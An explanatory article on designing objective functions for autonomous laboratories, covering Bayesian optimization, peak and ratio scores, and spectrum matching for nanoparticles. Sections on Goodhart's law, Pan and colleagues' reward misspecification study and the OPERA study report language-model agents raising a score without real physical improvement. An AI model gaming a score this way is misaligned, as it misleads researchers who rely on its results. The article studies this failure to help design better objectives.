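# Objective functions for autonomous experiments

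## How an autonomous experiment uses its objective

In an autonomous experiment, a program chooses the conditions, machines run the experiment, and the program uses the measured result to choose the next conditions. A laboratory that runs this loop by itself is called a self-driving laboratory. Chemists and materials scientists use such laboratories to raise reaction yields, grow crystalline films and find battery electrolytes. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces the design to Eve, a robot for early drug discovery. Eve's predecessor, Adam, chose experiments to decide between rival hypotheses about yeast genes, while Eve's loop mostly searched for good compounds.

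A campaign is a series of experiments that an algorithm chooses in pursuit of one goal. The goal is encoded in the software as an objective function, the rule that turns an experiment's results into the quantity the algorithm tries to maximize or minimize. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, argue that defining this quantity sometimes matters more than picking the algorithm, since the algorithm can only improve the quantity it receives.

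### One turn of the loop

A deliberately simple system has all the steps. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, had a robot mix food colouring and water until the mixture absorbed light as a target sample did. One turn goes like this:

1. The program chooses conditions, here the volumes of red, yellow and blue dye and of water, which must add up to 250 microlitres.
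2. The robot dispenses the liquids into one well of a plate and mixes them.
3. An instrument records a raw signal, here the light that the well absorbs at 400, 600 and 700 nanometres.
4. Software extracts a figure of merit, a single number that stands for the raw measurement. The dye task has three, one absorbance per wavelength. Elsewhere it might be the width of a diffraction peak.
5. The software computes the objective, here the mean squared difference between the three absorbances and the target's, with a minus sign so that higher is better.
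6. The program updates its surrogate model, which predicts the outcome of untried experiments and the uncertainty of each prediction.
7. The program looks for the conditions that maximize the acquisition function, a rating of how worthwhile each possible next experiment is. Those conditions start the next turn.

Each of these campaigns ran for 48 turns in about four hours. The first 12 mixtures in the Bayesian campaigns were random because the surrogate needs some initial data. Many laboratories train the surrogate on the score itself, but Qin and colleagues modelled each absorbance separately and then applied the scoring formula to the predictions (predict-then-score, for short).

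### Predicting experiments that nobody has run

Steps 6 and 7 make up Bayesian optimization, which *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes as the algorithm of choice for many optimization tasks in chemistry. It suits problems where each experiment is expensive and the formula linking conditions to results is unknown. According to Frazier's *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), it works well with up to about 20 adjustable variables and a few hundred experiments.

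The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which uses a whole family of curves rather than the single curve of an ordinary fit, and weights each by how plausible it is given the data. At any untried condition x, the family gives a bell-shaped distribution of possible scores, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The main component of a Gaussian process is its kernel, a formula for how strongly the results at two conditions should correlate. The correlation is close to 1 for nearly identical conditions and falls towards 0 as they become less similar. The software normally uses the data to estimate how fast it falls.

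With a single measurement the arithmetic is short. Take a scale on which the model expects a score of 0 with variance 1 before any experiment. Let y be the measured score, s² the variance of the measurement noise, and ρ the correlation between the measured condition and an untried one. Then

μ = ρy / (1 + s²)  and  σ² = 1 − ρ² / (1 + s²).

Suppose y = 2 and s² = 0.01. For a close neighbour with ρ = 0.8 the model predicts 1.58, with a standard deviation of 0.61. For a distant condition with ρ = 0.1 it predicts 0.20, with a standard deviation of 1.00, which is almost the state of knowledge before the experiment. With many measurements, matrices replace the single numbers. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the general form:

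μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y  and  σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(x).

Here y lists all the scores so far, k(x) holds the kernel values between x and each measured condition, K holds those among the measured conditions, and I is the identity matrix. The predictions behave as they do in the one-point case, so an unexpectedly high score raises the predictions for all conditions near the one that produced it.

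### Choosing between two candidates

The acquisition function has to weigh a good prediction against an uncertain one. In Bayesian optimization, "exploitation" means sampling where the model predicts good results and "exploration" means sampling where it is unsure. The upper confidence bound simply adds a bonus for uncertainty:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x),

where the researchers set κ, the size of the bonus. Expected improvement starts from the best score so far, b. An experiment that beats b counts for the margin by which it does so, and any other counts for nothing. Averaging over the predicted bell curve gives

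EI(x) = (μ(x) − b)Φ(z) + σ(x)φ(z),  with z = (μ(x) − b) / σ(x).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z.

Suppose the best reaction yield so far is 70%, and two candidates remain for the next experiment. Candidate A is a small variation on a recipe that already works, and candidate B is in an untested part of the range.

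| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield, μ | 72 | 66 |
| Standard deviation, σ | 2 | 8 |
| Chance of beating 70 | 84% | 31% |
| Expected improvement | 2.17 | 1.58 |
| Upper confidence bound, κ = 2 | 76 | 82 |

Given the same predictions, expected improvement sends the robot to A, and the upper confidence bound with κ = 2 sends it to B. With any κ below 1, the upper confidence bound would also send it to A.

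With a different acquisition function, the loop can look for experiments that would extend a set of trade-offs, such as between strength and cost, or that would most reduce uncertainty about how the system behaves, instead of optimizing a single property. The loop can also use a non-Bayesian optimizer. Qin and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Opus 5, choose the mixtures, and it could write and run its own analysis code. It matched the three targets within instrument error after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimization needed 21 and 34 for the first two and never matched the third. Each method was run once per target, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

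### Want, reading, figure of merit, objective

People tend to call four different things "the result", and an experiment can succeed on one while failing on another. The table lists all four for the dye task and for a campaign that Wakabayashi and Otsuka review, in which a self-driving system deposited films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor for high-voltage electronics.

| | Dye mixing | Gallium oxide films |
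|---|---|---|
| What the researchers want | A mixture with the target's spectrum | A single-crystal film fit for devices |
| What the instrument reads | Absorption at three wavelengths | The film's optical spectrum |
| Figure of merit | One absorbance per wavelength | Urbach energy, a measure of disorder taken from the edge of the absorption spectrum |
| Objective | Closeness to the target's three absorbances | The lowest Urbach energy |

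In the gallium oxide case, the objective turned out to match what the researchers wanted. They needed an electron microscope outside the loop to establish this.

Errors can enter before any measurement, because the program records the conditions it requested, which may differ from those the sample experienced. In *Golem*, Aldeghi, Häse and colleagues (2021) cite imprecise dispensers and thermostats as sources of this error. A heater's set point can also differ substantially from the temperature at the surface where a film grows, and the difference can drift over a campaign as equipment ages.

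An instrument may not measure everything that matters to the experimenter. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that three wavelengths do not determine a whole spectrum. Two mixtures can match at all three and differ everywhere else, so the wrong liquid can get a perfect score.

The figure of merit computed from a reading depends on analysis choices, such as the range over which software fits a curve. Wakabayashi and Otsuka give the example of optical spectrometers that use different lamps, gratings and detectors in different parts of the spectrum. Noise varies between these parts, so the reliability of a fitted value depends on where in the spectrum the fit falls.

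The next step is to choose the formula for the score. If the score is minus the distance from a target thickness, a film that is too thick gets the same score as one that is too thin by the same amount, even if only the thin film short-circuits.

Bayesian optimization is efficient because its surrogate model uses all past data, but *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers* (2017) warns that the model also retains faulty readings, which can slow or even prevent convergence. *Robust Bayesian Optimization with Student-t Likelihood* (2017) notes that a falsely bad reading only distorts the model, while a falsely good one can also be reported as the campaign's best result.

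### Why an optimizer makes errors worse

Suppose a laboratory instead runs 100 experiments on a fixed grid, and an artefact inflates the score in 5% of the range, perhaps because a by-product absorbs at the same wavelength as the product. About five experiments fall in that part of the range. The other 95 still describe the rest correctly, and the five stand out as a patch that somebody may want to check.

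If an optimizer samples once from a patch where an artefact inflates the score, the surrogate raises its predictions for the neighbourhood and the acquisition function favours it. The next experiments go there and are affected by the same artefact, and most of the remaining experiments can follow. The algorithm is working as designed, since Srinivas and colleagues describe its aim as concentrating samples where the function is large as fast as possible. They contrast this with always measuring where σ is largest. With a fixed kernel, that rule's choices don't depend on the scores, so false scores can't affect them, but it wastes experiments on poor regions. Concentrating samples is the source of the savings. *Driving school for self-driving labs* (Snapp and Brown, 2023) puts these at 10 to 600 times fewer experiments than a grid search for the same performance.

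The effect of measurement error depends on whether the error is random. The highest of 100 noisy scores is partly due to luck, whether an optimizer or a grid chose the points. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021), which concerns clinical trials, recommends choosing the winner by the surrogate's mean instead of its raw score, and then measuring it again independently. With random noise, an optimizer may even do better than a grid, because its repeated measurements in a promising region average out the noise. Repeated measurements don't remove a systematic artefact, because each one reproduces it, and the surrogate's reported uncertainty shrinks around a false value.

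A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about the option it ranks best. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictive model is accurate, stable, calibrated and trained on randomized data, yet the option it ranks best yields no benefit. This happens because optimization selects an option from the sparsely sampled region where the model is wrong. The example is artificial, but the paper links its mechanism to the ordinary behaviour of simple regressions with many variables.

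Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The damage depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, selecting for high values of the measure does little damage. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the very highest scores a higher score goes with a worse result. By that reasoning, a laboratory should worry more about a rare but enormous artefact than about everyday scatter.

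Score exploitation, which is unrelated to "exploitation" in Bayesian optimization, occurs when a score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. *OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often score exploitation happens. Language-model agents ran simulated optical experiments and saw a performance score, but not the physical reference used for comparison afterwards. When the score was the only feedback, 23.6–39.0% of decisions raised it with no physical improvement beyond measurement tolerance. The share fell to 0.9–1.9% when the agents also received separate readings of specific physical conditions, such as light falling outside the intended area. These figures include both decisions that changed nothing physically and those that did harm. They cover only language-model agents, so they don't establish a rate for Bayesian optimizers.

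### Three faults in an objective

An objective can use a measure that does not track the intended property, as when a by-product contributes to the reading. It can include every relevant quantity but weight them wrongly, for example by giving reagent cost too little weight against yield. It can also omit a requirement such as stability, so that a film that decays within an hour can still get the maximum score.

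Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested a similar classification on simulated tasks such as traffic control and insulin dosing. They trained software agents on nine flawed objectives and compared the results with the intended objectives. In one traffic task, the flawed objective used average speed instead of average commuting time. Small models let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the other cars moving fast and left its passengers stuck. Only one of the four objectives with wrong weights led to a drop in true performance, compared with four of the five that used a wrong measure, left out a cost or monitored only part of the system. Pan and colleagues class an ignored cost as a wrong measure. Nine hand-built cases can't show which fault is worst in general. But the flawed and intended objectives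 were strongly correlated in most of them, so a good correlation in early data is weak evidence that an objective is safe to optimize.

The faults also differ in how they can be repaired after the experiment. If the laboratory stored its figures of merit, it can correct wrong weights by recomputing every score. Correcting a wrong measure requires reanalyzing the raw signal or using another instrument, and adding an omitted requirement usually requires new measurements. Even with recomputed scores, the data may include few points near the best conditions under the corrected score, because the optimizer sampled mostly where the faulty score was high.

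## Peak heights, areas and ratios as targets

The simplest objective is one number taken from one trace. The choice of number can determine which condition scores highest, even if the instrument works perfectly and the optimizer finds the true maximum.

Suppose two reaction conditions each give one Gaussian peak, and the area under the peak is proportional to the amount of product. This area is height × σ × √(2π), where σ is now the width of the peak. Condition A gives a peak of height 1.0 and σ = 10, so its area is 25.1. Condition B gives a peak of height 0.8 and σ = 20, so its area is 40.1. An optimizer that maximizes height selects A, which makes 37% less product than B.

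Height is easy to read, and it ranks conditions correctly as long as every peak has the same shape. It fails here because the conditions also change the width. Area isn't always better, though. If a broad peak comes from a mixture of particle sizes and the researchers want uniform particles, they may prefer A.

### Area in a fixed window

Software often estimates a peak's area by summing the signal between two fixed limits. The table gives this estimate for the same two peaks, with limits 30 units either side of the centre.

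| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| True area | 25.1 | 40.1 |
| Area in the window | 25.0 | 34.7 |
| Area in the window if A also raises the baseline by 0.2 | 37.0 | 34.7 |
| Area in the window if A also makes a by-product | 35.5 | 34.7 |
| Area above a straight line between the window's edges | 24.3 | 19.2 |

The window cuts off the tails of B's wide peak, which reduces B's lead. A slightly cloudy sample can raise the baseline, and a rise of 0.2 across a window 60 units wide adds 12 to the score. The by-product in the fourth row has a peak half as tall as A's, centred 20 units away. Either the raised baseline or the by-product puts A ahead of B with no extra product.

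The last row uses a common correction, which draws a line between the signal at the window's two edges and counts only what lies above it. This removes the raised baseline but also much of B's real signal, because B's peak is still well above zero at the edges, so A scores higher again. A wider window would fix that but would include more signal from by-products. Fitting the product, the by-product and the baseline as separate curves avoids this trade-off if the fit is good, and comparing the whole spectrum with a target needs no window.

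### Cold atoms, where a tall peak can be the goal

Physicists who make ultracold gases face the same choice between height and area. They hold atoms in a trap, let the hottest ones escape, release the rest and photograph the shadow the cloud casts in a laser beam. The optical depth at each point of the image measures how strongly the cloud absorbs light there. Its peak corresponds to height, and its sum over the image, which is proportional to the number of atoms, corresponds to area. A warm cloud spreads quickly after release and leaves a wide, faint shadow. A Bose–Einstein condensate, in which many atoms share the lowest quantum state, forms a small, dense spot.

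*Bayesian optimization of Bose-Einstein condensation via evaporative cooling model* (2023) describes a search for laser-power curves that give a condensate with many atoms, using the final atom number as the target. The atom number is simple and matters to anyone who will use the gas, but it doesn't measure temperature. Evaporative cooling works by removing atoms, so a count of all atoms would be highest for a sequence that barely cools. Something else has to ensure that the atoms have condensed.

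Peak optical depth takes less computation. *Review and experimental benchmarking of machine learning algorithms for efficient optimization* (2023) lists a neural network that tuned 63 settings of an atom trap with optical depth as its target. Another group used optical depth as a proxy for phase-space density, which measures how close a gas is to condensing and which rises with more atoms and falls with temperature. A peak value doesn't measure the size of the cloud, so a small dense cloud can have the same peak value as a large one.

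Wigley, Everitt and colleagues (2015), in *Fast machine-learning online optimization of ultra-cold-atom experiments*, found that a few runs per setting were too few to determine the usual quantities accurately near condensation. They instead computed a cost, which the optimizer minimizes, from the parts of the image whose optical depth lay between two thresholds. The upper threshold was needed because the images saturated where the cloud was very dense. The cost was lower for clouds with sharper edges, so it reflected atom number only indirectly. In *Applying machine learning optimization methods to the production of a quantum gas* (2019), the cost was based on the number of atoms with almost no momentum, which grows when there are more atoms and when they are colder. This group avoided fitted curves because fits can be unreliable for the small clouds that are common early in a campaign.

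*Machine-learning-accelerated Bose-Einstein condensation* (2022) gives the most explicit formula, which combines atom number N with peak optical depth OD. The group left out temperature T because it is harder to determine in a condensate and requires a fit that may not converge. For an ordinary cloud released from a given trap, OD is proportional to N/T and phase-space density to N/T³. Substituting N/OD for T makes phase-space density proportional to OD³/N², which can be calculated without measuring temperature.

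That formula goes wrong once the gas condenses. The spread of a pure condensate depends on how strongly its atoms repel each other, which makes OD proportional to N^(3/5) and OD³/N² proportional to N^(−1/5). A condensate with twice as many atoms would score 13% lower. The group therefore added an adjustable exponent α. Apart from a separate factor, the cost is

C = −OD³ × N^(α − 9/5).

Setting α = −1/5 recovers the phase-space density of an ordinary cloud. For a pure condensate, the size of the cost is proportional to N^α, so any positive α rewards more atoms. A larger α favours atom number over low temperature, and the physicists have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

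### Chromatograms with several peaks

Chromatography separates a mixture by pumping it through a column, from which each compound emerges at its own time. A system that tunes the separation automatically needs one score for a trace with many peaks, which chemists call a chromatographic response function. The usual ingredient is the resolution of two neighbouring peaks,

R = 2(t₂ − t₁) / (w₁ + w₂),

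where t₁ and t₂ are the times at which they emerge and w₁ and w₂ are their widths at the base. At R = 1.5, two peaks of similar size barely overlap. A simple response function adds up the resolutions, gives a bonus for each peak and subtracts a penalty for a long run:

CRF = ΣR + an − b(t_last − t_max),

where n is the number of peaks, t_last is the time of the last one, t_max is the longest acceptable run, and a and b are weights. The penalty applies only to runs longer than t_max.

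Adding up resolutions can favour a worse separation. Suppose one method separates three compounds with resolutions of 1.5 and 1.5, and another gives 0.5 and 4.0. The sums are 3.0 and 4.5, so the second method scores higher although two of its compounds overlap badly. Capping each resolution at 1.5 changes the sums to 3.0 and 2.0, which ranks the first method higher. Scoring each method by its worst-resolved pair does the same.

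The formula includes a bonus for peaks because two compounds that emerge together look like one peak, so their poor resolution is left out of the sum. But because the formula counts peaks rather than compounds, a compound that breaks down in the column can raise the score by producing an extra peak. With a detector that identifies compounds, such as a mass spectrometer, the software can count only the ones that the chemists want to separate.

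### Ratios and small denominators

A ratio is a natural way to express efficiency. In mechanics, for example, energy-absorbing efficiency compares the energy a crushed part absorbs with the energy an ideal absorber would absorb. But a ratio can rise either because its numerator grows or because its denominator shrinks. If the target is yield divided by cost, a reaction with an 80% yield at a cost of 10 scores 8, while one with a 12% yield at a cost of 1 scores 12. An optimizer will select the second reaction even if a 12% yield is useless.

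Sometimes a ratio ranks reactions wrongly because its denominator omits some costs. If every reaction also needs an hour of machine time and a purification step, which together add 1 to both costs, the scores become 7.3 and 6.0. Any shared overhead above about 0.6 reverses the order, so it makes sense to check for missing costs before changing the formula.

If the costs are complete and the researchers still don't want the cheap reaction, they can set a minimum yield, for example by giving a score of zero to any yield below 60%. The score then changes abruptly at the minimum, which a smooth surrogate model represents poorly. Treating the minimum yield as a constraint, with its own model, avoids this problem. The researchers can also keep yield and cost as separate objectives. Neither reaction is better on both objectives, so the algorithm would report the two reactions and the researchers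 would choose between them.

Small denominators also amplify measurement error. Suppose the software's cost estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. The score of the 80% reaction is then either 7.6 or 8.4. The score of the 12% reaction is either 8 or 24, with an average of 16 instead of the correct 12. An optimizer will tend to pick conditions whose denominator was underestimated. Predict-then-score, with separate models for the numerator and denominator, at least shows how uncertain each prediction is.

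### Pseudomobility in the Ada laboratory

MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2019), in *Self-driving laboratory for accelerated discovery of thin-film materials*, used a ratio in place of a measurement that was too slow for the loop. Their robot, Ada, made films of spiro-OMeTAD, an organic material that carries positive charges ("holes") out of some solar cells. They wanted high hole mobility, meaning that the charges move easily. Measuring mobility validly typically requires a device with several layers, but Ada made and tested a simple film about every 20 minutes.

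Mobility is conductivity divided by the density of charge carriers and by the charge on each. Conductivity equals the conductance of the film divided by its thickness. Carrier density is proportional to the light that the charged molecules absorb, also divided by thickness. The thickness cancels, and without the constants the formula is

pseudomobility = (dI/dV) / A,

where dI/dV is the slope of current against voltage and A is the absorbance near 500 nanometres, where only the charged molecules absorb. Ada needed an electrical probe and a spectrometer and never had to measure thickness, which changes from film to film. The optimizer received the average over seven spots on each film.

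The formula holds only up to one dopant molecule per molecule of spiro-OMeTAD. Above that ratio, some molecules lose a second electron and absorb differently, so the search did not go higher. Because of the division, a film with few but mobile carriers can also score well even if it conducts poorly overall. MacLeod and colleagues note that too little doping lowers conductivity, while too much can make it harder for charges to enter the layer from the light-absorbing material next to it. The score can't reflect this second effect because it is measured on a single film on glass, without the light-absorbing material.

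Two campaigns of 35 samples each ended at the same conditions, about 0.4 dopant molecules per host molecule and 75 seconds of heating. This is good evidence that the search was repeatable, but it doesn't test the formula, because both campaigns used it.

Ada also photographed every film, but the photographs did not affect the score. One campaign first concentrated on a local maximum at high doping and long heating. The researchers later learned why from the photographs. Heating had made films with intermediate doping pull apart on the glass, and high doping prevented this. The damage affected the score but could not be identified from the score alone.

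### Power per dollar and cost per gram

Money in the denominator makes the objective closer to what a buyer wants. MIT News' *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments* describes CRESt, a platform that combines language models, Bayesian optimization and robots. Its users searched for a fuel-cell catalyst and reported the result as

power density / cost in dollars.

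They chose this ratio because these fuel cells rely on palladium and platinum, whose price is a major obstacle. After more than 900 chemistries and 3,500 tests in three months, the best catalyst contained eight elements and scored 9.3 times as high as pure palladium.

A catalyst could reach that figure with 9.3 times the power at the same price, or with the same power at about a ninth of the price. Because the ratio alone doesn't distinguish these cases, the researchers tested the catalyst in a working cell, which delivered a record power density with a quarter of the precious metal in earlier devices, so its high ratio wasn't due to low price alone. The ratio also depends on metal prices, so the ranking of catalysts can change without any new experiment, and it doesn't include how long a catalyst lasts. *Accelerating multimetallic catalyst discovery with robotics and agentic AI* (Peng, Liu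 and colleagues, 2025), a commentary on CRESt, describes balancing activity against stability as an unsolved problem for such catalysts in general.

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, put the cost on top and minimized the ratio. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures that make protein without living cells, and the robots of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested them. The objective was

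specific cost = (reagents + cell extract + DNA, in dollars per litre) / (protein, in grams per litre).

An earlier group had minimized only the cost of reagents, reducing it so much that the cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the total cost. Smith and colleagues therefore counted the cost of all three. Their best recipe cost $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the earlier one.

That 40% drop came about equally from a 27% rise in protein per litre, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams, and a fall of about 23% in cost per litre. The team usually fixed the amounts of cell extract and DNA, the most expensive ingredients, at lower levels than in the earlier recipe, so GPT-5 could improve the ratio mainly by getting more protein out of each litre. People also improved the DNA and cell extract partway through and gave GPT-5 access to the earlier recipe, so not all of the gain comes from its designs.

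The formula doesn't specify a container, but the container matters a great deal because the reaction needs oxygen. The robots screened 29,527 mixtures in plates with 384 tiny wells, while the $422 per gram figure comes from small tubes filled by hand. In the plates, the $422 recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre. Another recipe cost $430 per gram in tubes and made 0.72 grams per litre in plates, although its plate results varied widely. The second recipe is the better choice for someone who works with plates, even though its score is slightly worse.

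The campaign also scored recipes on only one protein, which glows and is therefore easy to measure. When the team tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, only six yielded enough to see on a standard gel. A low cost per gram for the test protein is weak evidence that another protein will cost little to make.

### How often the score rises alone

In OPERA, Xu and colleagues could count false gains because simulation let them check every step independently, which would be expensive in a physical laboratory. Their agents worked with three simulated instruments. One shaped a laser beam, one reconstructed an object's surface from projected patterns, and one recovered the phase of light from interference fringes.

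A decision counts as a false gain if the score rises by more than its measurement tolerance but performance against the hidden reference does not improve by more than its own tolerance. Xu and colleagues use "residuals" to mean the separate physical readings that some agents received along with the score.

The rates over 7,486 valid decisions depended on the instruction as well as the feedback.

| Instruction to the agent | Score only | Score and residuals |
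|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid step | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Give priority to raising the score at once | 39.0% | 1.9% |

More pressure to improve the score made matters much worse when the agent saw only the score, but made little difference when it also saw the residuals. The gap between the two kinds of feedback persisted for all 25 combinations of tolerances that Xu and colleagues tried.

The failures resemble the window problem with peak areas. In beam shaping, the score didn't fully count light outside the intended region, so it could rise even as light moved out of that region. In surface reconstruction, the score could rise as apparent coverage increased, even though the number of valid depth readings stayed the same. The problem was rarer with interference fringes, where a better fit to the measured light usually meant a better reconstruction.

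Most optimizers accept only one number, so it matters whether the residuals still help when summed. In a separate test, the rate of false gains was 39.5% with the score alone, 11.6% with one combined total of the violations, and 2.3% with separate residuals. A single penalty removed most of the false gains, but the agent did better when it could see which condition had failed. The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related loss of information. A single reward falls both when a robot carries out an experiment badly and when the algorithm chooses a bad experiment, so it can't show which one to fix.

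The residuals also helped agents reach the physical target and stay there. On 270 further problems, agents with residuals did so in 75.8% of cases, compared with 33.9–60.1% for four simpler strategies, including random choice and following the score alone. The agents had almost no advantage over Bayesian optimization with constraints, saving no experiments under familiar conditions and 2.6% of the budget under changed conditions. A fixed rule that used the same residuals without a language model came within 1% of the agents' overall budget. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from measuring the right physical conditions, and a laboratory could get much of it with an ordinary optimizer.

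Residuals don't guarantee a lasting result. In the interference task under changed conditions, 12 of the 40 runs that reached the target later fell below it. Xu and colleagues also tried some of the chosen procedures on real instruments. In the main set-up, surface reconstruction needed 60.0% of the available projections, compared with 95.8% for a standard sequence. They froze the procedures before this test and sent the agents no residuals, so the rates of false gains apply only to the simulations.

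## Matching a target spectrum in nanoparticle synthesis

Chemists who make metal nanoparticles usually want a particular size and shape, but a robot can't easily check either during a campaign. Electron microscopes show both directly, but they take time and skill to use, and Gleason, Dahl and colleagues (2024) note in *AuNR-SMA* that few laboratories have the hardware to automate them. An absorption spectrum is much easier to record. The sample needs no purification, which can change the mix of sizes, and the measurement covers every particle in the light beam. Many campaigns therefore set a target spectrum and score each sample by how well its spectrum matches the target.

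Matching a target spectrum works because light makes the free electrons in a gold or silver particle oscillate together, and the particle absorbs most strongly at the wavelength where the oscillation resonates. That wavelength depends on the particle's size and shape, and for gold nanorods mainly on the ratio of length to width. *Autonomous retrosynthesis of gold nanoparticles via spectral shape matching* (Vaddi, Chiang and Pozzo, 2022) notes that the shape of a spectrum is usually taken to reflect the kind of particles present and its height to reflect their number. The paper adds that height also depends on the spread of sizes, the solvent and the chemistry of the particle surface.

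Software can calculate the spectrum of a given particle, but inferring the particles from a spectrum is much less reliable because several different mixtures can produce nearly the same spectrum. Gleason and colleagues tried to make this inference by fitting a population of simulated nanorods to each measured spectrum, avoiding the spectral regions where stray spheres and leftover growth solution interfere most. For 41 samples of known size, the inferred and measured distributions of length and diameter overlapped by about 0.3 on average, where 1 would mean identical distributions. Gleason and colleagues consider that overlap reasonable. This level of agreement is useful for mapping trends, but it is a weak basis for claiming that a sample with the target spectrum contains the intended particles.

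### Selected features or the whole curve

A score can use a few features of the spectrum, such as the wavelength, height and width of the main peak, or it can compare the two curves at every wavelength. A common way to compare whole curves is

cosine similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the absorbances of the sample and the target at wavelength i. Two curves of the same shape score 1, and two curves that never overlap score 0. Another is the squared error, Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)², which is 0 only if the curves agree in height as well as shape.

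The table gives three scores for each of four imperfect samples. The target is a single Gaussian peak with σ = 40 nanometres. The squared error is divided by Σbᵢ², so a sample that absorbs nothing would score 1.

| Sample | Error in peak wavelength | Cosine similarity | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right shape, a tenth as strong | 0 nm | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Peak shifted by 20 nm | 20 nm | 0.94 | 0.12 |
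| Peak twice as wide | 0 nm | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Right peak plus a separate one half as tall | 0 nm | 0.89 | 0.25 |

Three of the four samples score perfectly on peak wavelength alone, including the one that contains a second kind of particle. The fourth, whose peak is shifted, ranks first on squared error. The faint sample scores perfectly on cosine similarity but ranks last on squared error. The best ranking depends on the purpose. The faint sample may contain exactly the right particles, but too few for a chemist who needs a gram of them.

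### An amplitude gate for silver nanoparticles

Mekki-Berrada, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Two-step machine learning enables optimized nanoparticle synthesis*, used cosine similarity but added a condition on strength. Their platform made silver nanoparticles in droplets flowing through narrow channels. The target was a simulated spectrum for triangular particles with 50-nanometre edges. The optimizer minimized

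loss = 1 − δ(A_max) × cosine similarity,

where A_max is the highest absorbance in the spectrum. The factor δ acts as a gate. It equals A_max/0.7 when A_max is below 0.7, it equals 1 from 0.7 to 1.2, and it equals 0 above 1.2.

| A_max | Cosine similarity | δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 | any value | 0 | 1 |

Without the gate, the first sample would rank best, with a loss of 0.02. Cosine similarity does not depend on a spectrum's overall strength, so a droplet with hardly any particles can match the target almost perfectly. Noise also lowers the similarity only slightly. If the root-mean-square noise is a fifth of the root-mean-square signal, an otherwise perfect spectrum still has a similarity of about 0.98. An optimizer could therefore settle on conditions that yield very little silver product and a poor measurement of it.

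The upper limit addresses the opposite problem, too much absorption. At an absorbance of 1.2, only about 6% of the light gets through, so the reading at the top of the peak is based on a weak signal.

Below A_max = 0.7, the gate lets the optimizer lower the loss by making the spectrum stronger instead of improving its shape. A spectrum with A_max = 0.7 and a cosine similarity of only 0.50 has a loss of 0.50, slightly better than the 0.51 of the faint but nearly perfect match in the table. At the upper limit, the loss of a perfectly matching sample jumps from 0 to 1 as its absorbance passes 1.2, even though the chemist might only need to dilute the sample. A smooth surrogate fits that jump as poorly as it fits the one created by building a minimum yield into a score.

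Each run tested 15 conditions with 20 droplets each, and the optimizer received the median loss for each condition. A bubble or a badly formed droplet hardly affects the median. But the median doesn't penalize inconsistency, so a condition that works in 11 droplets and fails in 9 gets a good score.

The campaign closed in on the target after 120 conditions, or eight runs. Microscopy then gave a less tidy picture. Only about 30% of the particles were triangles, and their edges were near 65 nanometres instead of 50. A mixture of shapes had come close to the spectrum of a pure population. The simulation may account for some of the difference in size, because real triangles tend to have rounded corners, which shift the absorption to shorter wavelengths, so a larger rounded triangle can resemble a smaller sharp one. (A gold nanoparticle robot in Glasgow, described by Jiang, Salley and colleagues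 (2022), in *An artificial intelligence enabled chemical synthesis robot*, also combined experiments with simulated spectra.)

Whether this counts as score exploitation depends on what the researchers wanted. Mekki-Berrada and colleagues describe their goal as making particles with a desired absorbance spectrum, and by that standard the campaign did well. For anyone who wanted triangular particles, the score improved much more than the product did. The gate couldn't have prevented this discrepancy, because it rejects unreliable readings and these readings were reliable.

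### Squared error when peaks don't overlap

Early in a campaign, most samples are far from the target, and their peaks may not overlap the target's at all. Vaddi and colleagues argue that squared error is a poor guide in such cases. They compared a target peak with three others of the same area, using both Euclidean distance (the square root of the squared error) and their own measure.

| Peak compared with the target | Euclidean distance | Amplitude–phase distance |
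|---|---|---|
| Same width, 5 units away | 3.34 | 0.55 |
| Same width, 6 units away | 3.34 | 0.62 |
| 1.6 times as wide, 5 units away | 3.01 | 0.57 |

Euclidean distance scores the first and second peaks the same, although the first is closer to the target. Once two peaks stop overlapping, moving them further apart doesn't change the score, so the surrogate has no slope to guide the search. Euclidean distance also rates the third peak as the best match despite its wrong width, because a wide peak of the same area is lower and squaring gives low values little weight.

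By the same arithmetic, a sample with no peak would be 2.36 from the target, closer than any of the three. An optimizer that starts far from the target could therefore improve its score by making no particles.

The amplitude–phase distance measures differences in the position of spectral features separately from differences in their shape. The software first rescales the wavelength range to run from 0 to 1. It then looks for a warping γ that lines up the sample's features with the target's by smoothly stretching and squeezing the wavelength axis while keeping both ends fixed. The amount of warping is the phase distance, and the remaining mismatch is the amplitude distance.

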